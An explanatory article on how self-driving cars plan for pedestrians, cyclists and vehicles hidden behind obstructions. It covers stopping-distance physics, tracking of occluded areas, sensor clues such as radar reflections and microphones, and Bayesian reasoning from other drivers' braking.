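# How self-driving cars plan for road users they cannot see in city traffic

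## Why is a hidden road user a problem for a self-driving car?

Occlusion-aware planning is the part of self-driving research that deals with people and vehicles a car's sensors cannot observe. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) work along a line of sight. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) gives common examples of what can block it, including a blind intersection, the summit of a steep street and a slow truck ahead. The area behind an obstruction is called an occlusion. The area the sensors can observe at a given moment is the field of view, and the self-driving car being discussed is the ego vehicle.

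A self-driving car is traveling at 25 mph on a city street, and a delivery van is double-parked ahead on its right. The lane past the van is empty. Someone may be standing just beyond the van's front bumper, about to cross, though usually nobody is. The car's sensors often return the same data in both cases, so the software must choose a speed for passing the van before it can tell whether someone is there.

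The hidden road user can also be a cyclist or another vehicle. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions involving Waymo's driverless taxis in 2023 and 2024, in which a city bus hid a car, a delivery truck hid a cyclist, and an SUV hid a vehicle turning left. The injuries were minor, and the official reports assign no blame. Apple, which was then testing cars in California, reported that safety drivers had to take over 11 times in 2023 because the sensors' view was obstructed.

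### From detected objects to a plan

A common design splits the driving software into stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, speed and type. Prediction estimates where each listed object will be over the next few seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed for those seconds, generates candidate motions, discards those that would hit an object at its predicted position, and picks the best of the rest for safety, comfort and progress. The cycle then repeats, every 0.2 seconds in the planner that Nyberg and colleagues built.

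The planner checks each candidate motion only against the list of road users that perception has reported. A pedestrian hidden behind a van is not on that list, so she has no predicted path and the planner finds no collision with her. The planner therefore treats the space behind the van as empty road, even without an explicit rule to do so.

Nyberg and colleagues assume that a car perfectly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight, and hidden road users are still a problem. They also note that modern predictors are good at forecasting the most likely course of events but often do not account for road users coming out of hidden areas, so ordinary prediction does not help much either. Some systems replace separate stages such as detection and prediction with a network trained to turn sensor data into driving actions. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Driving in Occluded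 Environments* that such a network cannot learn a direct link from a dangerous object to a safe action when the object is missing from its input.

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small physical test. One wheeled robot drove towards a crossing where a wall hid a second, moving robot. With a controller that ignored the occlusion, the first robot kept its course until the second came into view, too late to avoid a collision. With the occlusion-aware controller, it steered away from the hidden area before detecting the second robot and reached its goal. The test covers one layout with slow machines, but it isolates the fault well because both controllers faced the same obstacle and differed in what they did before it appeared.

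### How much road a car needs to stop

How late is too late follows from school physics. Let the car travel at speed v, let t be the delay between a person's appearance and the moment the brakes bite, and let a be the deceleration. During the delay the car covers v·t. Braking at a constant rate then takes v/a seconds, during which the average speed is v/2, so the car covers another v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

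d = v·t + v²/(2a)

If a car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s, it needs about 7 m to stop from 17 mph (7.6 m/s), with 2.3 m covered during the delay and 4.8 m during braking. From 25 mph (11.2 m/s) it needs about 14 m. The distance nearly doubles when the speed rises by half, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives 17 mph as the speed of a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old who came out between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica in January 2026.

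Both values are plausible. The RAC's *Stopping distances* reproduces the official British braking distances of 6 m from 20 mph and 14 m from 30 mph, which imply a deceleration of roughly 6.5 m/s². Nyberg and colleagues assume slightly weaker braking (5 m/s²) and a shorter delay (0.2 s). People take much longer to start braking. *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, a release from the British road-safety charity Brake, gives the Transport Research Laboratory's estimate of 1.5 s for the average driver's thinking time, against the 0.67 s behind the official figures. With a 1.5 s delay, stopping from 17 mph takes 16 m instead of 7 m. Software can avoid most of that extra distance by reacting faster, but the car still needs the same distance to brake.

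The formula also runs backwards. Set d to the distance the sensors can observe to be clear, and solve for the highest speed from which the car can still stop within it:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the same delay and braking, 5 m of clear view allows 14 mph, 10 m allows 21 mph and 20 m allows 31 mph. Rule 126 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* sets the same limit for British drivers, who should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

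Nyberg and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that drove too fast to stop within the distance it could see. The car approached the crest of a hill with a target speed of 15 m/s (34 mph), while its view ahead shrank from 50 m to 15 m. Another car was stopped just out of view. A planner that checked only visible objects stayed close to the target speed, so the car could not stop in time. With the study's values for delay and braking, stopping from 15 m/s takes 25.5 m, but the car had only 15 m.

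A van makes the calculation harder than a hilltop does because the danger comes from the side. The ego vehicle may see a hundred metres of lane past the van, yet a person could enter that lane a few metres ahead. Suppose a child comes into view one metre from the ego vehicle's path, walking at 5 km/h, the speed of the child dummy in a standard European test of emergency braking. She enters the path 0.72 s later. An ego vehicle at 25 mph covers 8 m in that time and needs 14 m to stop. If it is more than 14 m away when she appears, it can stop. If it is less than 8 m away, its front can get past before she steps out, though she might still walk into its side. Between 8 and 14 m it can do neither, and braking only reduces the speed of impact. At 17 mph this range shrinks to between about 5.5 and 7 m, and at 11 mph it disappears.

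Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) note in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that young children can run at twice the test speed. At that speed, the 0.72 s becomes 0.36 s, the delay takes up 0.3 s of it, and the speed at which the stretch disappears falls to 0.7 m/s, which is below walking pace. The researchers also worked out a fuller speed limit for a car passing parked vehicles that could hide a child, and similarly found that even without worst-case assumptions, the car has to slow down dramatically to avoid a collision.

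Whether a car can avoid a hidden road user depends a good deal on how much time passes between the road user coming into view and contact. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OnCue* by inserting hidden road users into recorded traffic and varying when they came into view, while keeping the place and time of the conflict the same. In matched encounters with cyclists, lengthening this time cut the collision rate of one established planner, PDM-Closed, from 59.1% to 5.5%. They also searched a library of 1,316 manoeuvres for each encounter. In some encounters, the car could still begin a safe manoeuvre after the road user appeared. In others, the search found a safe manoeuvre only if the car began earlier, so a planner that waits for a detection fails in those encounters however quickly it reacts.

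### Collision and needless slowing

Obeying the formula at every van would often slow the car unnecessarily, because a city street has a van or something like one every few metres, and nearly all of them have nobody behind them. A planner can therefore err by driving too fast past a hidden person or by slowing down when nobody is there. The second error is called over-caution, meaning slowing or stopping that wastes time or reduces comfort or traffic safety without a matching reduction in collision risk.

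Germany's road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), require drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see, but also forbid them to hold up traffic by driving too slowly without good reason. Human drivers balance these demands by accepting some risk. Graubohm and colleagues observe that even prudent drivers do not usually crawl past every place that could hide a child.

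If the sensor data are the same with and without a pedestrian, the planner has to choose the same speed for both situations. A lower speed means the car hits fewer people when someone is there but loses more time when nobody is, so the planner can't reduce both errors at once. Older path planners face the same tradeoff, according to *Planning Paths through Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2022). They either plan only through space they know to be clear, which limits speed, or assume that unknown space is free, which makes collisions more likely.

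Wang, Jia and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and travel time in simulation. A car started 120 m from an intersection at 6 m/s, and a parked truck hid crossing pedestrians from it. A controller that held a set speed avoided a collision in 74% of 50 trials and took 9.3 s. One that braked whenever it estimated any risk avoided a collision in 98% and took 31.4 s. Pedestrians arrived every few seconds in this simulation, so the slower controller had people to brake for. If a parked van hid someone only once in a thousand times, braking would lose a similar amount of time but prevent far fewer collisions.

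Training a planner to be safer can also slow it down. Ma and colleagues further trained a learned planner on demonstrations of safe responses to emerging road users, without adding sensors. In held-out encounters where a safe response was still possible after the road user appeared, its collision rate fell by 54.8 percentage points. When they removed the road user, the retrained planner travelled 12.7 m less on average in 8 seconds than the original.

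This trade-off usually holds, but a poor planner can be worse than necessary on both counts. Nyberg and colleagues added a safety filter to their simple planner. The filter overrides any plan that leaves no safe fallback manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop. The car now stopped in time behind the crest. But because the filter intervened only at the last moment, the car braked hard whether or not anything was there, then accelerated sharply when the road proved empty.

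Engineers can ease the trade-off in three ways. One is to get more information by remembering what the sensors observed earlier, using indirect clues, or moving to where the view is better. Zhang and Fisac give the example of a car stuck behind a truck. The car slows and edges sideways until the oncoming lane comes into view. German regulations similarly let a driver who must give way at an unclear junction edge forward.

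A planner can also use the fact that the car will see more in half a second than it does now. Zhang and Fisac argue that avoiding every position a hidden road user could reach (the reachable set) is needlessly conservative because it ignores the car's ability to react later. Contingency planning accounts for that ability by choosing one first step, shared by all its plans, and preparing different continuations for different later observations.

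The remaining way is to estimate probabilities and accept a small, explicit risk. In the truck simulation, a controller of this kind designed by Wang, Jia and colleagues matched the any-risk controller's 98% in 23.5 s instead of 31.4 s. However, its risk estimates came from the same model of pedestrian arrivals that generated the test, an advantage it would not have on a real street.

### Seen and then hidden, never seen, partly visible

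How much information a planner has about a hidden road user depends on how that person came to be out of view. If a cyclist rode behind a bus two seconds ago, the car may already have measured her position, direction and speed. She is now 8 m further along if she kept riding at 4 m/s, or less far if she braked. The software can therefore narrow her position to a stretch of road, provided it keeps tracking her after it stops detecting her.

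If a pedestrian was already behind a van when the van came into view, the car has never detected her and doesn't know her position, her speed or even whether she exists. To allow for her, its planner has to assume a phantom road user, one that could be in the occlusion although no sensor has detected it. For this case, *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) starts from an estimate that covers the whole occlusion and every speed within the limits. If the occlusion has known boundaries, both the area and the range of speeds can shrink. If it has none, the estimate covers only the part nearer the field of view but still has to include every speed. Remembering earlier detections doesn't help with a road user the car has never detected. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski,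 Meyer and Lauer (2018) criticised an earlier method because it improved the tracking of objects already detected but ignored those not yet observed.

A road user can also be partly hidden, such as a child whose head shows above a bonnet or a bicycle whose wheel sticks out past a bumper. The sensors pick up part of the road user, but perception may not add it to the list the planner receives. Ma and colleagues count a road user as visible once a line from the sensor reaches any part of it within 80 m. They confirm this over three consecutive frames at ten frames a second, then date the visibility back to the first frame. That is reasonable for a test bench, but a car on the road cannot backdate what it sees. If its software waits for the third frame, 0.2 s have passed, and at 25 mph the car is 2.2 m closer. If the detector does not recognise the visible part as a child, the planner receives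 the same list as if the child were completely hidden.

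## How does the car keep track of what it cannot see?

To plan for hidden road users, the software must first work out where they could be, so it finds the shape of each occlusion. It traces straight lines, called rays, outward from each sensor. Each ray ends where it meets a solid object or reaches the sensor's maximum range, and everything beyond that point is hidden. Connecting the ends of the rays outlines the field of view on a plan of the street.

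Lidar can physically trace much of the area a car can see, since each pulse travels along a ray. *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties* (Theunisse, 2024) outlines this area directly from a small robot's lidar readings. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) instead simulates the rays in recorded traffic, treating each detected road user as an obstacle. It sorts the surroundings into clear space, space that a detected road user occupies, and unresolved space, which is the only place a hidden person can be.

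Much of the space the car cannot see doesn't matter, because it is inside buildings or gardens. The software therefore compares the hidden space with a detailed map. In *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024) take the area of each lane and remove the part within the field of view, which leaves the area where a road user could be. They also treat pavements and pedestrian crossings as lanes, with people in them instead of cars.

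### Placing phantom road users

The simplest way for a planner to fill the remaining space is to place a few individual phantoms. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* puts a phantom vehicle at the start or end of each occlusion, depending on whether the vehicle would be entering or leaving the field of view. Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz (2025), in *From Shadows to Safety*, use several types of phantom, each with its own behaviour. Tan and colleagues try many candidate positions, placing cars in lanes, facing the direction of traffic, and pedestrians on crossings, walkable areas and road edges. They keep a candidate only if its whole outline fits in the hidden area, so a narrow gap can hide a pedestrian but not a car.

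*Foresee the Unseen* (Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to cover hidden road users of every possible shape and orientation. It assumes that any point in the hidden area could be part of a road user. The method therefore can't overlook a trailer at an odd angle, but it also makes the car allow for vehicles too small to exist.

Each phantom also needs a range of speeds with an upper limit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that at a blind junction, a hidden car could always be going fast enough to make pulling out unsafe. Without a limit, the ego vehicle could never go. The simulations in *Share the Unseen* let hidden cars travel at anything from zero to 120% of the speed limit, only in the direction of their lane. The method lets pedestrians move in any direction, but more slowly.

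The choice of these limits affects both safety and traffic flow. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, 2022) lists what a hidden vehicle may be doing, which includes standing still, driving at a reasonable speed or, at worst, driving the wrong way. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 sets a minimum list of foreseeable behaviour that a car's software has to consider, but engineers still have to choose the numerical limits.

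The edge of the occlusion nearest the self-driving car's path usually matters most. Suppose an occlusion on a cross street begins 20 m from where the two paths meet, and hidden cars may drive at up to 13 m/s (29 mph). A car at the edge could arrive in 1.5 s, while one 30 m away needs at least 2.3 s. The car at the edge could also arrive at 2.3 s by driving more slowly, so a plan that is safe against a car at the edge driving at any speed up to 13 m/s is also safe against cars further back. The planner can then check one position instead of hundreds.

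This shortcut fails when hidden road users differ in speed. A pedestrian 3 m from the ego vehicle's path, walking at 1.4 m/s, arrives later than the car 20 m away. It also fails if the ego vehicle has ruled out a fast vehicle at the edge but not one further back, which can happen when the planner remembers earlier observations.

### Growing and trimming the hidden set

The method of Orzechowski and colleagues does not use earlier observations. In every planning cycle, it assumes that a vehicle could be just beyond the edge of the visible area, moving at any speed up to the limit, even if the car saw that piece of road a second ago. In 2018 they suggested tracking occluded areas to improve this, and several groups have since built methods that do so.

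The principle is that a stretch of road that was clear a moment ago can only contain someone who has had time to get there. The software keeps a set of all the states (positions, and in some methods speeds) that a hidden road user could have. In each cycle it first grows the set to include every state that its members could have reached since the last cycle. It then deletes every state that is now in view:

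new hidden set = (reachable set of the old hidden set) − (current field of view)

At the start, the set contains every possible state of a road user outside the field of view. States can be deleted safely because the sensors would have detected anyone in them, and the planner would now treat that person like any other detected road user. Driving systems learned from data can also carry information forward from earlier frames, but here the memory is an explicit set, so it can be used in safety proofs.

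Here is an example with one lane behind a parked truck. The ego vehicle is driving towards a cross street at a steady 8 m/s (18 mph). Cars on the nearest lane come from the left, and a truck stands at the near kerb between 15 and 23 m to the left of the ego vehicle's path. Its sides are 3 m and 5 m from the middle of the lane. The rest of the cross street is in full view. If D is the ego vehicle's distance from the middle of the lane, similar triangles give the hidden stretch, measured along the lane from the point where the paths cross:

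near edge = 15D / (D − 3), far edge = 23D / (D − 5)

Two planners assume that hidden cars drive at up to 13 m/s, accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² and never reverse. One starts over each cycle, while the other keeps a record that nothing has entered the hidden stretch since the start.

| Time | Ego vehicle's distance from the lane | Hidden car, without memory | Hidden car, with memory | Earliest arrival, without memory | Earliest arrival, with memory |
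|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 28 m | 16.8–28 m away, up to 13 m/s | 16.8–28 m away, up to 13 m/s | 1.3 s | 1.3 s |
| 1 s | 20 m | 17.6–30.7 m away, up to 13 m/s | 17.6–28 m away, up to 12 m/s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 2 s | 12 m | 20–39.4 m away, up to 13 m/s | 20–28 m away, up to 7 m/s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |

By the last row, the truck hides everything from 20 to 39.4 m. A car that was behind the truck at the start was at most 28 m away, and it cannot reverse, so it is no farther away now. It must also be at least 20 m away, or it would be in view, so it has covered at most 8 m in two seconds. The fastest it could be going now is 7 m/s, which it reaches by starting at 1 m/s and accelerating the whole time. If it is 20 m away at that speed and keeps accelerating, it reaches the ego vehicle's path in 2.0 s.

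The ego vehicle needs to travel about 16 m to clear the lane, and it is roughly at the last point where it can still stop short. If it accelerates gently at 1 m/s², it clears the lane in 1.8 s, before the arrival of any car that the planner with memory has to consider. The planner without memory has to allow for a car arriving in 1.5 s. The ego vehicle would need to accelerate at more than 3 m/s² to clear the lane by then, so it brakes.

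If the ego vehicle slows down anyway, the remembered set soon empties. When the ego vehicle is 6.4 m from the lane, the near edge of the hidden stretch has moved past 28 m, and a car hidden at the start could no longer be anywhere in that stretch. The truck still hides a long stretch of road, but the planner with memory can rule out a car there.

Memory mainly removed fast cars from the set, because they would already have come into view. A stationary car can stay hidden as long as the view doesn't change. If the ego vehicle stopped 12 m from the lane to wait, the set would hardly shrink further, because a car standing 28 m away could pull off at any time and reach almost 7 m/s by the near edge. Movement by the ego vehicle or by whatever blocks its view would help.

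### What tracking gains in tests

*What lies in the shadows?* (Nager, Censi and Frazzoli, 2019) uses earlier observations of free space to track the regions where hidden pedestrians could be, called dynamic shadow regions. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas* (Wang, Burger and Stiller, 2021) applies the idea to hidden cars and tracks their possible speeds as well as their possible positions.

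The software represents each hidden lane section as a rectangle, with position along one side and speed along the other, and divides it into cells 0.2 m long and 1 m/s high. In each cycle, every cell grows according to how hard a car can accelerate or brake. The software then cuts up the grown cells and merges them back into a fixed grid to keep their number from growing too fast. Merging rounds outward, so the resulting set is slightly too large but never too small. The software deletes a cell as soon as any part of its road comes into view. Updating one hidden lane section took under 30 ms on a laptop.

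To check that the set did not miss any hidden cars, Wang, Burger and Stiller placed 1,000 simulated cars in the hidden area with random speeds and let them accelerate and brake at random. The set covered every car that stayed hidden. In one of these tests, the ego vehicle drove at 10 m/s past another vehicle doing 5 m/s, and the set no longer included high speeds. When they swapped the two vehicles' speeds, the set no longer included low speeds, because a slow car could not have stayed hidden behind the faster vehicle.

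They then compared a simple planner using this set with one using the memoryless assumption of Orzechowski and colleagues. When the car merged onto a main street past a fixed obstruction, the set was almost empty after about 3.5 s. When the obstruction was a slow-moving vehicle, the set was almost empty after about 2.5 s. In both cases the car with memory braked less and drove faster overall, with the same guarantee against collision. The researchers chose these scenarios because only a short stretch of road was out of view and both its ends were observable. Where a wall hides a street that continues out of sight, new cars could enter unobserved at the far end at any moment, so tracking does no better than the worst-case assumption.

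Gaspar Sanchez and colleagues extended tracking to the full width of the road, following positions but not speeds. Several of the same researchers argue in *Evaluating Sequential Reasoning about Hidden Objects in Traffic* (2022) that methods become overcautious when they ignore previous observations. The clearest comparison is in *Share the Unseen*, which simulates a car turning left across traffic at a German intersection while a building and a passing car block parts of its view. The planner without memory stopped the car and kept it waiting even after the passing car had left the intersection, because that car now hid part of the lane from the right, where another vehicle could have been approaching. The planner with memory used earlier observations to rule out a vehicle there, so the car slowed down for the building but did not stop.

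The same study added a roadside sensor that sent its own field of view by radio. This didn't help the planner without memory, because the passing car hid the same lane from both sensors. With both memory and the roadside sensor, the car could cross at its target speed. Memory also makes late messages useful. If a message shows that a stretch was clear three cycles ago, the software expands the area hidden at that time by the distance a road user could have moved in three cycles. Any part of the stretch outside the expanded area must still be clear.

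The researchers tried this with three real trucks on a test track. One had to turn right out of a side road, and its trailer would make it swing briefly into the opposite lane. A construction truck drove past and blocked the view of that lane for both the turning truck and the parked truck that served as the roadside sensor. The software correctly determined that the lane behind the construction truck was still empty, even when several messages went missing. The report gives no passing times, so the test shows that the method runs on real hardware but not how much time it saves.

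Theunisse measured how much time memory saves, using small robots with real lidar in lanes half a metre wide. He tested six of the 300 traffic situations that Gaspar Sanchez and colleagues had simulated. With error margins for imperfect sensors, delays and steering, memory shortened the crossing significantly in three of the six, and his summary figure shows a saving of 2.2 s. The robots drove at 0.4 m/s, so the size of the saving doesn't carry over to a street, but the pattern probably does. Memory helped most when a departing vehicle hid the neighbouring lane for a long time. In the other situations, the margins left too little of the road in view to rule out hidden road users.

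Theunisse also measured the smallest gap between two cars that the robot would use:

| Planner | Without memory | With memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sensor and control errors | 3.9 m | 2.7 m | 31% |
| Allows for these errors | 6.7 m | 4.7 m | 30% |

Memory reduces the gap by about the same proportion in both rows, but the planner with memory and error margins needs a larger gap than the memoryless planner that ignores errors. On a real car, better sensing could therefore reduce the gap as much as memory does.

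These tests used situations where tracking could matter, whereas Tan and colleagues looked at eight scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic and counted how many hidden candidates memory would remove. For each candidate, their method searches for a past path that would have kept it out of view and on suitable ground in every remembered frame, and discards the candidate if it finds none. Increasing the memory from one frame to twenty cut the number of candidate hidden cars by 18% and candidate hidden pedestrians by 22%. That reduction is useful, but the staged examples left almost no candidates. The count also doesn't measure the time saved, and removing a few candidates at a critical edge could matter more than removing many elsewhere. Because the search tries only a limited sample of past paths, it might also discard a state that a real person could be in. That is acceptable for finding dangerous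 test cases, which is the paper's purpose, but it would undermine the guarantee in a planner.

A planner that tracks only positions must always assume that a hidden car could be travelling at maximum speed. Nyberg, van Haastregt and Tumova (2024) therefore also track bounds on the speed of hidden vehicles in *Highway-Driving with Safe Velocity Bounds on Occluded Traffic*. The thesis *Occlusion-Aware Autonomous Highway Driving* tested this approach on recorded situations where another vehicle cuts in. The car could drive up to 18 km/h faster than with existing occlusion-aware methods, but the method did not always find a bound, and the car still sometimes braked too hard. The possible gain in speed is smaller in city traffic, which moves more slowly.

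Compared with a planner that ignores occlusions, tracking can also make a car slow down. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a hidden car approached the same intersection as the self-driving car. Without tracking, the self-driving car kept its speed until the other car came into view. With tracking, it braked beforehand, let the other car pass and drove on. Because it had slowed down, it detected the other car one step later, but was already prepared.

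### Where the memory goes wrong

A planner without memory recovers from a missed detection at the next scan, but one with memory can keep the mistake. Theunisse found that, very rarely, his lidar got no returns from another robot. The software then computed open road where the robot was and deleted that area from the hidden set. The next scan detected the robot again, but the software did not restore the area, so the planner still took it to be empty. He warns that collisions are then likely. A vehicle driving well above the assumed speed limit could also drop out of the set, by moving further in one cycle than the set grows. He suggests adding every lidar return within the road boundaries back into the set.

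Another remedy is to mark less of the area as clear. *Share the Unseen* counts a point as clear only when there are enough measurements to be certain, and Nyberg and colleagues, whose simulated car approached the hill crest, propose shrinking the field of view by a small margin. Theunisse also allows for old data by shrinking the field of view by the distance a hidden car could drive between the scan and its use. At 13 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s removes 1.3 m along every edge. Such margins can slow the car or keep it from getting through. In one test, a parked vehicle blocked the robot's view of the lane it had to enter. In the hardest layout, the planner with memory and no margins got through in all seven runs, while the planner without memory never did. Once Theunisse added the margins, the planner with memory also failed in all seven. He then switched off one error allowance at a time and found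 that those for the field of view slowed the robot most.

Errors in the map or in how the software uses it are harder to notice, since the software places no phantom where the map has no lane. The example with the parked truck assumed that cars could enter the hidden stretch only from its ends. If the map omits a driveway 35 m away, a car can pull out behind the truck unseen, and the planner will still treat the road as clear. Assumptions about how people use the road have the same effect. Wang, Burger and Stiller assume that hidden vehicles follow the middle of the lane. Theunisse objects that the method then counts the full width of the road as visible when only the middle is, so it could miss a motorcycle riding near the edge. *Share the Unseen* drops this assumption in its simulations but uses it in its tests with real trucks. It models pedestrians only on pavements and crossings, so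 it does not account for a person who steps into the road between two parked cars.

The method works less well for pedestrians, even with a perfect map. The truck example worked because a car can't reverse and must come in from one end, but a pedestrian can enter from either end and turn round at any time. If the self-driving car sees that the pavement beside a 6 m van is empty and then loses sight of it, people walking in from both ends at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere along that stretch within two seconds.

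Doors make the problem worse. Someone can walk out of a house onto a pavement that was empty half a second earlier, or the driver of a parked car can open the door and step into the lane, and no earlier view of the street could have revealed them. To allow for them, a planner would have to place a new phantom at every doorway and parked car in every cycle, so on such a street it would behave much like a planner without memory. Tan and colleagues require a hidden pedestrian to have a past on mapped walkable ground, so their method would rule out someone who had just left a building. For pedestrians among parked cars, *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2021) uses the cars and people in view to estimate how likely someone is to emerge.

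## What clues give away a hidden road user?

Memory helps little with pedestrians among parked cars, so the planner needs evidence that someone is there now. Some of this evidence is physical, such as feet visible under a parked car or engine noise from around a corner. The rest comes from the reactions of people who have a better view than the self-driving car.

### Feet, radar echoes, light and sound

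The underside of a parked car is perhaps 15 cm above the road, and a person's feet may show through the gap. Whether a sensor can detect them depends on how high it is mounted. Suppose the sensor is 15 m from the near side of the parked car and the feet are 2 m beyond that side. A bumper sensor half a metre above the road can detect the lowest 10 cm of the person's shoes. A roof sensor 1.8 m up detects nothing, because its line of sight slopes down more steeply and meets the road underneath the car. Less of the feet is visible as the self-driving car approaches. At 5 m, even the bumper sensor can detect only the lowest centimetre.

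Radar can detect a completely hidden person if its signal can bounce off a suitable surface. Car radars emit waves about 5 mm long. A house wall is smooth at that scale and reflects them like a mirror, whereas it scatters visible light in all directions. Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Around Street Corners*, used house fronts and rows of parked cars as mirrors. The signal travels from the radar to the wall, on to the hidden person, and back by the same route. The radar measures only the length of the route and the direction of the returning signal, so the person appears to be behind the wall. The software gets the wall's position from lidar, checks that the line from the radar to the detection passes through the wall, and moves the detection to the matching point on the near side, so that a person who appears 6 m behind the wall is placed 6 m in front of it.

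These faint echoes are hard to pick out among thousands of direct ones. The software uses the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes, to suppress echoes from everything that is standing still. A neural network then searches several successive scans for pedestrians and cyclists. The system uses radars cheap enough for mass production, and in real street scenes it could warn of a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist before they came into direct view.

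The same steps limit what the software can find. It removes a child waiting motionless behind a van along with the rest of the stationary scene. It also needs a smooth surface at least 1 m long at the right angle, which a street may not have. Because the Doppler shift gives only the speed along the signal's path, the software assumes that the person is moving parallel to the wall. This assumption fits a cyclist on a cross street better than a child running from a front door into the road. Researchers are still working on tracking hidden objects with radar of this wavelength, for example in *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar* (2026).

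Lasers can also detect objects around corners, but because walls scatter their light, the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance to the wall, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal. According to Scheiner and colleagues, such methods worked only on scenes a few metres across in 2019, even with lasers a thousand times stronger than the eye-safety limit.

Ordinary light can also reveal a hidden road user. A low sun can cast a pedestrian's shadow onto the road ahead of them, and at night a car's headlights light up a junction before the car comes into view. But clouds remove the shadow, daylight hides the glow, and pedestrians don't have headlights. Scheiner and colleagues note that earlier camera-based methods for locating hidden objects needed highly reflective targets, a dark background or a second obstacle in a helpful place.

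Sound bends and bounces round corners far better than light. In *Hearing What You Cannot See*, Schulz, Mattar and colleagues (2020) mounted an array of microphones on the roof of a research car. Sound from one side reaches the nearer microphones first, and its direction can be worked out from the delays, which are at most 1.5 ms across half a metre. At a blind corner, much of the sound reflects off walls on its way to the car, so it arrives in a characteristic pattern of directions. The software uses that pattern to estimate whether a vehicle is approaching, and from which side, before it comes into view.

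The microphone system detected hidden cars with an accuracy of 0.92 when the research car was stationary, as when waiting at a junction, and 0.84 when it was driving. The 0.84 figure applies only within one type of surroundings, because nearby walls change the sound pattern. Microphones are therefore most useful for detecting hidden cars at junctions, and less useful for pedestrians and cyclists, who make very little noise.

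A vehicle or roadside sensor with a better view could also report by radio what it detects, as a parked truck did in the *Share the Unseen* track test. But most streets have no such sensor, and most cars do not share their detections. A child carries no transmitter, so an equipped vehicle or sensor has to detect her first. When no message arrives, the planner can't assume that the road is clear.

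### What another driver's braking reveals

Suppose a self-driving car and another car, slightly ahead in the next lane, are both approaching a pedestrian crossing. The other car blocks the self-driving car's view of the near end of the crossing, and its driver brakes for no reason that the self-driving car can detect. A pedestrian may have stepped out, or the driver may have missed a turning.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the pedestrian. Let H mean that someone is in the hidden part of the crossing and C that the driver brakes:

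P(H | C) = P(C | H) · P(H) / [P(C | H) · P(H) + P(C | not H) · P(not H)]

P(H), the prior, is the probability that someone is there before the planner considers the clue. P(C | H) is how often a driver brakes when someone is there, and P(C | not H) is how often a driver brakes when no one is. The result becomes the planner's new belief, the probability it assigns to something it cannot observe.

In an invented but plausible example, someone is hidden there on 2% of approaches. The driver has a clear view and brakes 90% of the time when someone is there, and 5% of the time, for other reasons, when nobody is. In 1,000 approaches, someone is there 20 times and the driver brakes in 18 of them. Nobody is there the other 980 times, and the driver brakes in 49 of them. Someone is therefore there in 18 of the 67 cases where the driver brakes, so braking raises the probability from 2% to 27%. That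 is probably worth slowing down for, although nearly three times out of four nobody is there.

If the driver keeps going, the probability falls to 2 in 933, or 0.2%. That looks like strong evidence that the crossing is clear, but it depends on the assumption that the driver can see it:

| Situation | Brakes if someone is there | Brakes if nobody is there | Chance of a person if the driver brakes | Chance if the driver keeps going |
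|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, free-flowing traffic | 90% | 5% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Driver's own view often blocked | 50% | 5% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Clear view, stop-and-go traffic | 90% | 30% | 6% | 0.3% |

In the second row, braking still raises the probability of a hidden road user more than eightfold, but if the driver keeps going, the probability falls only by about half. In the third row, drivers brake all the time, so braking is weak evidence.

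Pedestrians can also give away a hidden road user. A pedestrian who stops at the kerb on an apparently empty road may be waiting for a cyclist that the self-driving car cannot see behind a bus. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a robot moving through a crowd, where a person who slows down or makes a detour may be avoiding somebody the robot cannot detect.

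The movements of other cars can also suggest that a road is clear. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) describes a car waiting to turn right at a T-junction, where parked vehicles block its view of the road it will join. Other cars keep turning left across that road, which suggests that nothing is coming, or at least nothing close.

### Where the probabilities come from

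To use Bayes' rule, a car needs to know how drivers behave with and without a hidden person in front of them. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) measured this in a driving simulator. Five people drove for about an hour each, approaching a crossing where a pedestrian might come out from behind a bus stop, which produced 1,440 encounters. Software sorted the drivers' movements (distance to the crossing, speed and acceleration over the last half second) into ten typical patterns and counted how often each pattern occurred when a given square of road ahead was occupied.

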